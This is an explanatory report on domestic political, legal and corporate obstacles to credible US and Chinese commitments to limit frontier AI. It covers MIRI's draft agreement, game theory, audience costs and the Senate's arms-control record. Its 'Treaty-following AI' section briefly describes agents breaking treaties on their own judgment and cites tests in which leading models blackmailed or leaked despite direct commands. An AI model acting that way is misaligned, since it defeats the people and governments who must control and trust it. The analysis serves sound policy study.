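# Domestic political and corporate obstacles to credible US and Chinese commitments to limit AI

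## What it would take for the United States and China to bind themselves

Nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, are based in the United States and China. These models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some researchers fear that later models could escape human control. Scientists, officials and some company leaders have therefore called on the two governments to agree on limits.

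A restraint commitment is a state's promise to limit the development or use of advanced AI through a treaty, agreement, law or pledge. It is credible if the state is able to keep it and has reason to, so that its rival believes it. The rival's belief matters because a government that holds back alone gains little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

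The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As of December 2026, neither has accepted a binding limit.

Much of the work on AI agreements concerns verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A government can use verification to learn what its rival is doing now, but it learns much less about what the rival's next leader will do or whether the rival's ministries can control its companies. Those are questions about domestic politics, and the easiest way to study them is to ask what each government would have to do at home to carry out a draft agreement.

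### What one draft would demand

MIRI's researchers argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, is therefore severe. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, explains its fifteen articles in plain language. The United States and China would sign first and run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. Other countries would join later.

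The core of the draft is a cap on training, which Scher and colleagues measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a company would have to disclose its code and data beforehand and wait for written approval from on-site inspectors representing both countries. Above 10²⁴, nobody could train without a special exemption. The draft also caps further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP so that developers could not get around the limits by building on them.

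These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To comply, every leading AI company in both countries would have to stop its main line of work.

Because nobody can see a training run from outside, the draft relies mostly on tracking chips. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, and move it into a declared, monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. The cutoff is low to limit how fast an unmonitored cluster could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach it, while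 100,000 would need less than three hours.

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so a cap on computation alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Governments would therefore have to ban or supervise work on more powerful general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Each government would need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalize violators. The United States and China could also place auditors inside each other's high-risk organizations, including former AI labs.

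Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. They sketch a slower path that starts with a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later adds caps. The incident channel agreed in 2026 belongs among the early steps. But even a promise to give advance notice would raise the same domestic questions as the full draft, though with less at stake.

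### The four requirements

Each government would have to adopt the commitment, keep it through changes of leadership, make its companies obey it, and hold its own military and intelligence services to it.

Adoption normally includes ratification, the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding. The draft has no article on ratification. The 120-day clock starts when the agreement enters into force, but the draft leaves open how that happens. An earlier related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word "treaty" instead of "agreement", but the choice of word does not determine which approval American law requires.

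After approving an agreement, governments would also need domestic law before they could punish companies for breaking it. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States implemented through a 1998 act. Congress passed that act about eighteen months after the Senate approved the convention, even though the chemical industry largely supported it. An AI agreement with a 120-day deadline would need most of its legislation ready before anyone signed.

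The draft has no end date, and its authors think the two countries might have to maintain the halt for decades. Twenty years would include five US presidential elections and, on the usual schedule, four congresses of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither country could loosen the terms without the other's consent, but either could leave on twelve months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

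The drafters try to discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country, or disable them, while the remaining members observe. This requirement is weak because a government that leaves to build more powerful AI is the least likely to give up its chips. If it refuses, the other members can only threaten sanctions or force, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

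The drafters estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to keep track of. Hardware is harder to track, and they think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If that is roughly right, US officials have failed on a large scale to enforce their own export rules, and Chinese officials would have to find a great many chips whose owners have good reason to hide them.

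American companies and researchers could also challenge limits on AI in court. If the government seized chips, the Constitution would entitle the companies that owned them to compensation. Researchers could argue that a ban on publishing violates their freedom of speech. The closest precedent for such a ban is the US rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

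The last requirement is the most awkward because the government has to police itself. The chip rules do not exempt armies or spy agencies. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This may be the only way to get defense ministries to accept the draft, but it also makes those sites the natural place to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines the process on its own territory.

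Their remedy is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. But the draft requires the whole Executive Council to consent to each visit, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection of itself. The treaty version on the book's website avoids this by letting a majority of a fifteen-member council order a visit, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that for a military base.

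The draft would protect officials who report violations by their own government to the coalition or to another member state, and other members would offer them asylum. The United States and China both treat disclosing military secrets to foreigners without authorization as a serious crime, so each would have to change its secrecy laws to allow such reports.

### Who decides in each country

The US president negotiates and signs treaties, but ratifying one requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. When all 100 attend, 34 can block a treaty, and senators have sometimes blocked arms control treaties. Presidents can avoid this vote by using a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only simple majorities in both houses, or a sole executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress.

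Whichever route a president chose, Congress would still have to provide the money and enact most of the criminal penalties. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force as domestic law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. Courts would later hear the companies' claims about property and speech. The president commands the armed forces and directs the intelligence agencies, and congressional committees oversee both.

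In China the formal steps look similar. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes on ratifying important ones. In practice the Communist Party's Politburo decides, and above all its small Standing Committee under Xi Jinping. Chinese courts answer to the Party and would not overturn its choice. If Xi wanted an AI agreement, no body comparable to the US Senate would block its ratification.

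Carrying out a halt would involve many more people. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. Provincial and city governments pay for data centers and compete to attract AI companies, so some of them would lose from a halt. People disagree about how far the Party can direct the companies.

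The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the State Council, so a civilian AI regulator would have no authority of its own over a military data center. An American regulator inside the Commerce Department would have much the same problem with the Pentagon. In both countries, only the top leader could settle a dispute between the regulator and the military.

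### Unwilling or unable

A government may fail to commit because its leaders do not want the limit or because they cannot deliver it. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He was unwilling to accept such rules, and no senator or judge was holding him back. Xi called at the same meeting for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They could do that without capping training, so his call is weak evidence that he would accept a cap and no evidence that he could enforce one.

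Unwillingness can pass quickly. MIRI argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss, and that seems right for leaders. A bad enough accident might change a president's mind within a week. It might also change senators' minds, which shows that the line between unwillingness and inability depends on whose will is in question. A president who is 10 votes short cannot ratify a treaty because some senators are unwilling to approve it. Likewise, a Politburo that cannot get a province to close its data centers is facing local officials who would rather keep them open.

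A more basic obstacle is that neither government can bind its successors. A later Congress can repeal the laws of an earlier one, and a new Politburo can reverse course, however frightened the signatories were.

An outsider will often struggle to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to bind itself. A leader who dislikes a deal can blame the Senate or stubborn local officials, and a leader who sincerely wants one may still fail to carry it out. The rival has to guess which problem it faces, because bargaining helps only when the leader is unwilling. For instance, Chinese negotiators could make an agreement more attractive to a sitting president by offering trade concessions, but no offer would give that president power over the next one.

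## The theory of credible commitment between rivals

A government deciding whether to hold back on AI has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose each country prefers mutual restraint to a race. Let R be the value of mutual restraint, set the value of racing at 0, and let L be what a country loses if it holds back while its rival cheats. If p is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is worth pR − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than racing only when

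p > L/(R + L).

This is the compliance threshold. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) puts the same condition in words, writing that a country can rationally hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is constrained too.

### Working through the numbers

Nobody knows the true values of R and L, but suppose R is 10 and L is 30, so that being cheated is three times as bad as mutual restraint is good. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75. The rival complies only if it meets all four domestic requirements, from adopting the commitment to controlling its own military. If each has a 0.9 chance of being met, independently of the others, p is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Restraint would lose 3.8 on average, so the deal fails even though the rival would probably have complied. For p to reach 0.75, each requirement would need about a 0.93 chance of being met.

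If inspectors catch cheating early, the victim can start racing again before it falls far behind. Suppose this cuts L to 10. The threshold then falls to 0.5, and a p of 0.66 is now enough. Good verification can therefore make up for some weakness in domestic politics. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, recommends making cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance becomes the sensible choice.

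| Case | L | Threshold | p | Average value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent requirements | 30 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −3.8 |
| The same, with early detection | 10 | 0.50 | 0.66 | +3.1 |
| Failures always come together | 30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | +6.0 |
| Failures never come together | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −6.0 |

The last two rows show how much p depends on the independence assumption. With the same four chances of 0.9, p could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on whether the failures tend to happen together. Some probably would, because a leader strong enough to push an agreement through at home may also be strong enough to discipline companies and generals, and one change of leader could undo all four requirements at once. But a leader might also win approval by promising the military a loophole, in which case success on one requirement makes failure on another more likely. An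 analyst who multiplies the four numbers could therefore be wrong about whether the deal is worth making.

A commitment is also less credible the longer it has to last. If a country has a 98% chance of keeping an agreement in any given year, its chance of keeping it for 20 years is only about 67%. But even if a halt is meant to last decades, a government that can detect a breach within a year and respond mainly needs to trust its rival for that year. The 20-year figure matters most when a country has to do something it cannot quickly reverse, such as destroying chips.

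The threshold is also unlikely to be the same in both countries, because a country with a large lead can survive a short breach by its rival more easily than one that is already behind. Each country has to meet its own threshold, and its willingness to comply depends on what it expects the other to do. Two governments that prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because neither is confident enough to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

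### When cheating is tempting

So far, racing has been worth 0 whatever the rival does. A more realistic model lets a country gain T by racing while its rival holds back. Restraint then pays only if p > L/(R − T + L). With R at 10, L at 30 and T at 5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.86.

If T is greater than R, the country prefers cheating to mutual restraint, and no value of p is high enough to change that. It does better by racing whether the rival complies or cheats, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help and may make things worse, because a trusting rival is easier to exploit. The only remedy is to change the payoffs. For instance, if T is 15 but a cheater can expect to lose 10 through sanctions or retaliation, cheating is worth only 5 and the threshold returns to 0.86.

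The prospect of losing future cooperation can also deter cheating. Suppose compliance brings 10 every year, while cheating brings 15 once and then nothing because the agreement collapses. If a government values each year at a fraction d of the year before, compliance is worth 10/(1 − d) in total, which is more than 15 whenever d is above one third. Most governments are at least that patient. But if cheating could bring 100, d would have to be above 0.9 for compliance to be worth more. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world permanently would have an even stronger reason to cheat, since its rival might never get the chance to retaliate.

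### Time inconsistency

A government can also make a promise sincerely and later have good reason to break it, even if its goals never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) calls such a plan inconsistent. In one of its examples, a government does not want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

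The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains the problem as one of timing, using a two-period model. In period one, people act on what they expect the government to do in period two. By period two, no policy can change those actions. A government that chooses its policy afresh in period two therefore ignores how expectations of that policy affected what people did in period one. Kydland and Prescott write this missing effect as ∂x₁/∂π₂, the change in period-one behavior x₁ caused by period-two policy π₂. The problem arises even without an unforeseen shock and even when the government wants the same thing as its citizens.

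Suppose the United States promises to cap training for ten years if China dismantles its largest chip clusters. Once China has done so, the United States has much of what it wanted, but the cap still holds back its own companies. A president who reconsidered the cap then would be tempted to lift it. Chinese officials can foresee this, so they may refuse to dismantle anything. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

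Threats have this weakness too. A country's threat to leave the agreement at the first violation is hard to believe, because after a small violation, staying in will probably still be better for it than a race. Its rival can therefore cheat in small steps. One answer is to agree on modest penalties that a government would be willing to impose.

Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their policies affect people's decisions today. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. A similar delay on lifting an AI limit would give the rival time to respond. But Kydland and Prescott would allow faster changes in emergencies, and a government that wanted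 to leave an AI agreement would probably claim an emergency. The "extraordinary events" clause in MIRI's draft has the same weakness.

Governments have put some of this theory into practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's research, and thinks the reforms arguably helped keep inflation low. But monetary policy is an easier case than AI, because statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, whereas a secret training run might go undetected for years.

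Elections make commitments even less credible. Kydland and Prescott point out that a new administration changes people's expectations before its officials have done anything. By the same logic, a rival may start to discount an American promise as soon as a candidate who opposes it leads in the polls.

### Bargaining at two tables

Leaders sometimes keep promises even after the other side has delivered. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to remove controls on US oil prices. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) reports that the Germans and Japanese irreversibly carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted. Carter could have broken his promise at that point, but he kept it.

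Putnam argues that Carter kept the promise he made at Bonn because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage, and because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. This suggests that an AI agreement would be more likely to hold if officials in both capitals wanted limits for their own reasons. But Carter had little to gain militarily from breaking his word, so the Bonn case is weak evidence about a promise that would affect the balance of power.

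Putnam describes diplomacy as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one table, and at a second table each bargains with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. The set of agreements those people would approve is the leader's win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Domestic approval need not be democratic. Putnam cites the London Naval Treaty of 1930, where the Japanese military had a special role in ratification. China therefore has a win-set too, even if Xi Jinping can get a formal vote whenever he wants one. Americans will find it hard to estimate because it depends on what generals, ministries and provinces will actually carry out.

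A small win-set can be useful in a negotiation. Suppose the two countries are negotiating how many inspections each must accept every year. China will accept up to 60. A simple majority of US senators would approve any deal with at least 20, so the negotiators can settle anywhere from 20 to 60. If the deal needs two thirds of the Senate, and the last senators required insist on at least 40, the range shrinks to 40–60. American negotiators who want more inspections are then in a stronger position, because they can truthfully say that the Senate would reject fewer than 40. But if approval had to be unanimous and one senator demanded 70, no deal would be possible.

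Putnam credits the general point to the economist Thomas Schelling. Carter's negotiators used it when bargaining with Panama over the canal. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators had to find the treaty acceptable.

But a negotiator with a small win-set may promise something and then fail to get it approved. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the leader is willing to keep the promise but unable to. He thinks the US separation of powers, including the two-thirds rule, helps American negotiators drive a hard bargain but makes other countries warier of dealing with them.

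Public attention can shrink the win-set further, since it often draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. This is one reason diplomats prefer secrecy. An AI agreement that imposed large costs on companies would be hard to keep secret, and the companies would have a strong incentive to recruit allies.

### Why vetoes work in both directions

A veto point is a person or body that must consent before a policy can change. If three bodies must consent to a change, and each independently agrees half the time, the chance that all three agree is one in eight. This makes an agreement harder to adopt, but also harder to break if the same three bodies must consent to its repeal. A government with many domestic constraints may therefore be difficult to negotiate with, but its promises may be more credible once made.

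The earlier example shows how much this might help. If the rival has already adopted the agreement, only three requirements remain uncertain, and p rises from 0.66 to 0.73, still just below the 0.75 threshold. If the veto points also raise the chance of keeping the agreement from 0.9 to 0.95, p reaches 0.77 and restraint becomes the better choice.

Veto points can make a commitment credible only if leaving an agreement needs the same consent as joining it. It often doesn't, and US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. Veto points can also prevent a country from keeping its promises. A legislature that can block repeal can usually also refuse to fund inspectors or pass criminal penalties.

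The classic historical case of credible commitment is England, which North and Weingast study in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). They argue that a ruler can make a promise believable by building a reputation for keeping promises or by accepting constraints that make it hard to break them. They report very seldom seeing reputation work. Rulers who were fighting for survival cared little about their ability to borrow later, so they took the money immediately available.

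In 1617, for example, James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders charged 14% on the first long-term loans of the early 1690s, but 3% by the 1730s.

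North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the government more because it was less free to cheat them. They acknowledge that economic conditions also mattered, but argue that these cannot explain why borrowing grew so suddenly. They also argue that the settlement lasted because the main parties had reasons to keep it. Parliament could threaten to remove another king, and it gave William III enough tax revenue to fight France in return for its new powers.

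The political scientist David Stasavage argues in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2001) that multiple veto points improve credibility only under some patterns of partisan interests. In a later book, he finds that Britain's better access to credit after 1688 had as much to do with the growth of the Whig Party as with the new constitution. English-style institutions would probably not have had the same effect in France, given the balance of political forces there.

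This objection matters a great deal for AI. Parliament protected lenders because it represented people with wealth to lend, but neither the United States nor China is represented in the other's government. A veto in either country would protect the rival only if someone at home held it and wanted to keep the limit, whether because they feared AI accidents or a new race. If AI companies had more influence over the veto holders than supporters of the limit did, extra veto points would mostly help the companies.

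### Audience costs

Voters and political allies might also punish a leader for breaking a promise. An audience cost is the domestic punishment a leader faces for going back on a public threat or promise. The idea comes from research on threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the greater the punishment for backing down.

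Suppose a determined leader would lose 5 points in a war and a bluffing leader 20, while either would lose 1 point for each week the crisis had lasted if they backed down. If the other side looks firm, a bluffer does best to give up early. A determined leader can stay longer and, after the fifth week, would rather fight than retreat. As the weeks pass, bluffers tend to drop out, and the rival has more reason to believe those who remain. Without these audience costs, a bluffer could hold out for just as long and lose nothing by retreating.

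In Fearon's model, observable military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Since Fearon expects democratic leaders to face stronger audiences, he predicts that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

The reasoning can extend to promises. A leader who gains T by cheating and R by complying will keep a promise if the audience cost of breaking it is greater than T − R. If T is 15 and R is 10, an audience cost above 5 would be enough for the rival to rely on the promise.

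However, a restraint commitment differs from a threat in ways that weaken the argument. Voters can see a leader back down in a public crisis, but they cannot punish a leader for a secret military program. They may not want to punish an open breach either. If enough Americans came to see an AI limit as a gift to China, a president might gain votes by breaking it. Researchers have tested audience costs using records of past crises and survey experiments, and they still disagree about how often such costs matter.

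Some political scientists also reply that autocrats can face audience costs without elections, if people with power can work together to remove the leader and would think worse of a leader for backing down, and if foreigners can see that removal is possible. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because he did not personally control the KGB, and most of those officials kept their jobs afterward. Argentina's military junta ousted three presidents between 1976 and 1983. Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, controlled the police and could destroy anyone who criticized them, so a foreign government had little reason to think they would be punished at home for breaking a promise.

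On this view, a Chinese leader who had to answer to a collective leadership could make fairly credible promises, even though China is an autocracy. Xi has gathered more control over appointments and security than his recent predecessors had, which makes him harder to punish and should make his promises less credible. Even a strong Politburo would reassure Washington only if its members objected to breaking an AI limit, and they might prefer to break it.

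### Treaty-following AI

All these devices depend on people who are willing to punish, veto or obey. The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building part of the commitment into the technology. States would design their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to help with a banned training run, whoever was in power. If this worked, the commitment would not depend on each government's continued good faith.

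The article argues that ordinary AI agents could make treaties less credible. An agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without orders because it judged that the breach would help its government. The rival could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Such an agent would also be less likely than a human official to refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press.

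The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. It would also need reliable agents, but the article cites tests in which leading models disobeyed direct commands not to blackmail people or leak information. Even with perfectly reliable agents, a government could train another model without the restriction or have people do the forbidden work, so its rival would still need to verify that it was doing neither.

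## How the US Senate has voted on arms control treaties

The two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block a treaty. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, where senators had to decide whether to limit American power in return for an adversary's promise. They approved most of these treaties, but some approvals took years, and some presidents had to promise billions of dollars in extra military spending to secure approval.

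### From signature to ratification

After the United States signs a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can recommend the treaty, oppose it, pass it on without a recommendation or do nothing. If it does nothing, the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the committee reports a treaty but the full Senate does not finish considering it before that Congress ends, the committee has to report it again.

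On the floor, senators first consider the treaty's text, which they can amend by simple majority. They then take up a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent, and can attach conditions to it, also by simple majority. Opponents can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it. Only the final vote needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. The president then decides whether to ratify the treaty.

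The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts the Senate's conditions by their effect. A reservation changes what the United States is legally obliged to do. For example, when the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the United States' right to use them where they would minimize civilian casualties. An understanding explains how the United States reads a term, and a declaration gives the Senate's opinion. Other conditions require the president to act, such as by certifying a fact or reporting to a committee. Changing the treaty's text is more drastic because the president then has to reopen negotiations with the other side.

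Conditions on a treaty need only a simple majority, so 51 senators can attach one that the president or the rival country could never accept. A treaty's supporters therefore need a majority against every hostile amendment as well as two thirds in the final vote.

### The record

In the 60 years to 2015, the United States signed around 20 agreements that limited its weapons or military activities, and the Senate voted down only one (Woolf, 2015, *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*). It did not vote on three other treaties when it would probably have rejected them, but it later approved two of them.

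The table lists the main cases. Most of the vote counts come from *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018). The last column compares the votes in favor with the minimum needed.

| Treaty | What it limits | Signed under | Senate vote | Result | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space | Kennedy (D), 1963 | 1963 | 80–19 | 14 |
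| Non-Proliferation | Spread of nuclear weapons | Johnson (D), 1968 | 1969 | 83–15 | 17 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | Missile defenses | Nixon (R), 1972 | 1972 | 88–2 | 28 |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Carter (D), 1979 | None | Shelved | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | Ground-launched missiles | Reagan (R), 1987 | 1988 | 93–5 | 27 |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1991 | 1992 | 93–6 | 27 |
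| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 1997 | 74–26 | 7 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear tests | Clinton (D), 1996 | 1999 | 48–51 | 19 short |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Obama (D), 2010 | 2010 | 71–26 | 6 |

This record probably makes treaties look easier to approve than they are. Presidents seldom sign a treaty they expect the Senate to reject, and nobody counts the agreements that negotiators dropped or weakened for that reason. The Senate also blocks treaties more often by not voting on them than by rejecting them. Woolf cites a tally of 108 treaties blocked this way and 22 rejected, covering treaties of every kind since the country's founding.

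The sample is also small. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. Congress approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15, the chance that Democrats had signed both would be one in seven, so the difference could easily be luck. Four successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%. These cases cannot be used to calculate the odds for an AI treaty, and are more useful for seeing how presidents won or lost particular votes.

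### SALT II

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, or SALT II, set broad limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. President Carter signed it on June 18, 1979, and sent it to the Senate four days later. He had a reputation for being soft on defense because he had canceled the new B-1 bomber and promised in his inaugural address to work toward eliminating nuclear weapons. In November 1978, one of his aides had calculated that he would need to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators to get the treaty approved.

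Few senators understood the treaty well enough to judge it for themselves. "It hurts your head," Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter, adding that most of his colleagues looked for somebody they could trust. Carter therefore needed the support of a respected senator who put more weight than most on military strength. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a strong reputation on military affairs.

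As Kreps and colleagues recount, Nunn offered to support the SALT II treaty in return for more defense spending. He and two other senators asked for growth of at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3%. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4% on December 12, 1979. By then the treaty was in trouble for other reasons. In August, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings and made senators more worried about detecting violations. The Foreign Relations Committee had backed the treaty by only 9 to 6. At the end of December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate.

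The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid or late August. No one can test that, but the treaty's prospects clearly worsened with each month of delay.

The United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the SALT II treaty for years without the Senate's consent. Ronald Reagan had opposed the treaty, but said as president in 1982 that he would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and the Soviet government agreed to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, dates the end of this policy to May 1986, after Reagan had accused the Soviet Union of violations. The arrangement depended on what each leader thought of the other's behavior, and Reagan could end it with a statement.

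### Chemical weapons and the 28 conditions

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to an AI agreement because it opened ordinary companies to foreign inspectors. The United States signed it in January 1993. President Clinton submitted it to the Senate that November, and the Senate held hearings from 1994 to 1996. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, but supporters doubted they had enough votes and waited until after the presidential election. The Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, in time for the United States to ratify it before it took effect on April 29.

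Senators attached 28 conditions that together are almost as long as the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Supporters and opponents had agreed on these conditions and had removed five others that would have stopped Clinton from ratifying. Clinton made the required certifications the next day.

Several conditions protected companies. If an owner refused consent to a short-notice inspection, inspectors would need a criminal search warrant. Samples they collected in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory. If an employee of the inspection body leaked trade secrets and the body would not waive that person's legal immunity, the United States would withhold half its annual contribution. The president also had to certify every year that the convention was not significantly harming the legitimate business of chemical,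 biological and pharmaceutical companies.

Senators could attach the same conditions to an AI treaty. A ban on sending samples abroad could become a ban on sending model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training records abroad, so Chinese inspectors would have to rely on analysis done inside the United States. Chinese officials would probably demand the same rule, which would make cheating harder for both countries to detect.

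The Senate also required its own consent to any later amendment of the convention. The same condition would be a serious problem for a limit on AI training, which governments would have to tighten as algorithms improved. If each revision needed 67 votes, the limit would probably fall behind the technology. The convention keeps its list of restricted chemicals in an annex, and the Senate asked only for notice, a report and consultation on proposed additions to that list. An AI treaty could avoid the need for repeated votes by putting its computing thresholds in a similar annex.

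The delay might do even more damage. The Senate approved the convention more than four years after the United States signed it. MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, after four years a model within a fixed cap on computation could be as capable as one that needed about 80 times as much computation at signing.

### Why the test ban failed

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, let it sit for almost two years. In 1999 Democrats threatened to hold up other Senate business unless the treaty came to the floor. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, was confident he could defeat it and offered a vote within days.

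Democrats reluctantly accepted the deal because the alternative was no vote until the next Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, it allowed 18 hours of floor debate and one amendment from each party's leaders. Supporters therefore had little chance to write conditions that might have satisfied doubtful senators, as they had done for the chemical weapons treaty. The Senate held three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee, compared with 23 days of committee hearings for the INF Treaty.

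Opponents charged that the Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests at its Arctic test site. Clinton admitted that such tests were hard to detect, but pointed out that the treaty would create a network of 321 monitoring stations and allow countries to request on-site inspections. His defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, argued that any test small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily.

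Senators also asked whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing. The government was spending $4.5 billion a year on a program to maintain them by other means. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators they could not guarantee the program would succeed, but said the next day that they were confident in it if Congress fully funded it. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, objected that the ban would last forever. A halt on AI that might have to last for decades would draw the same objection.

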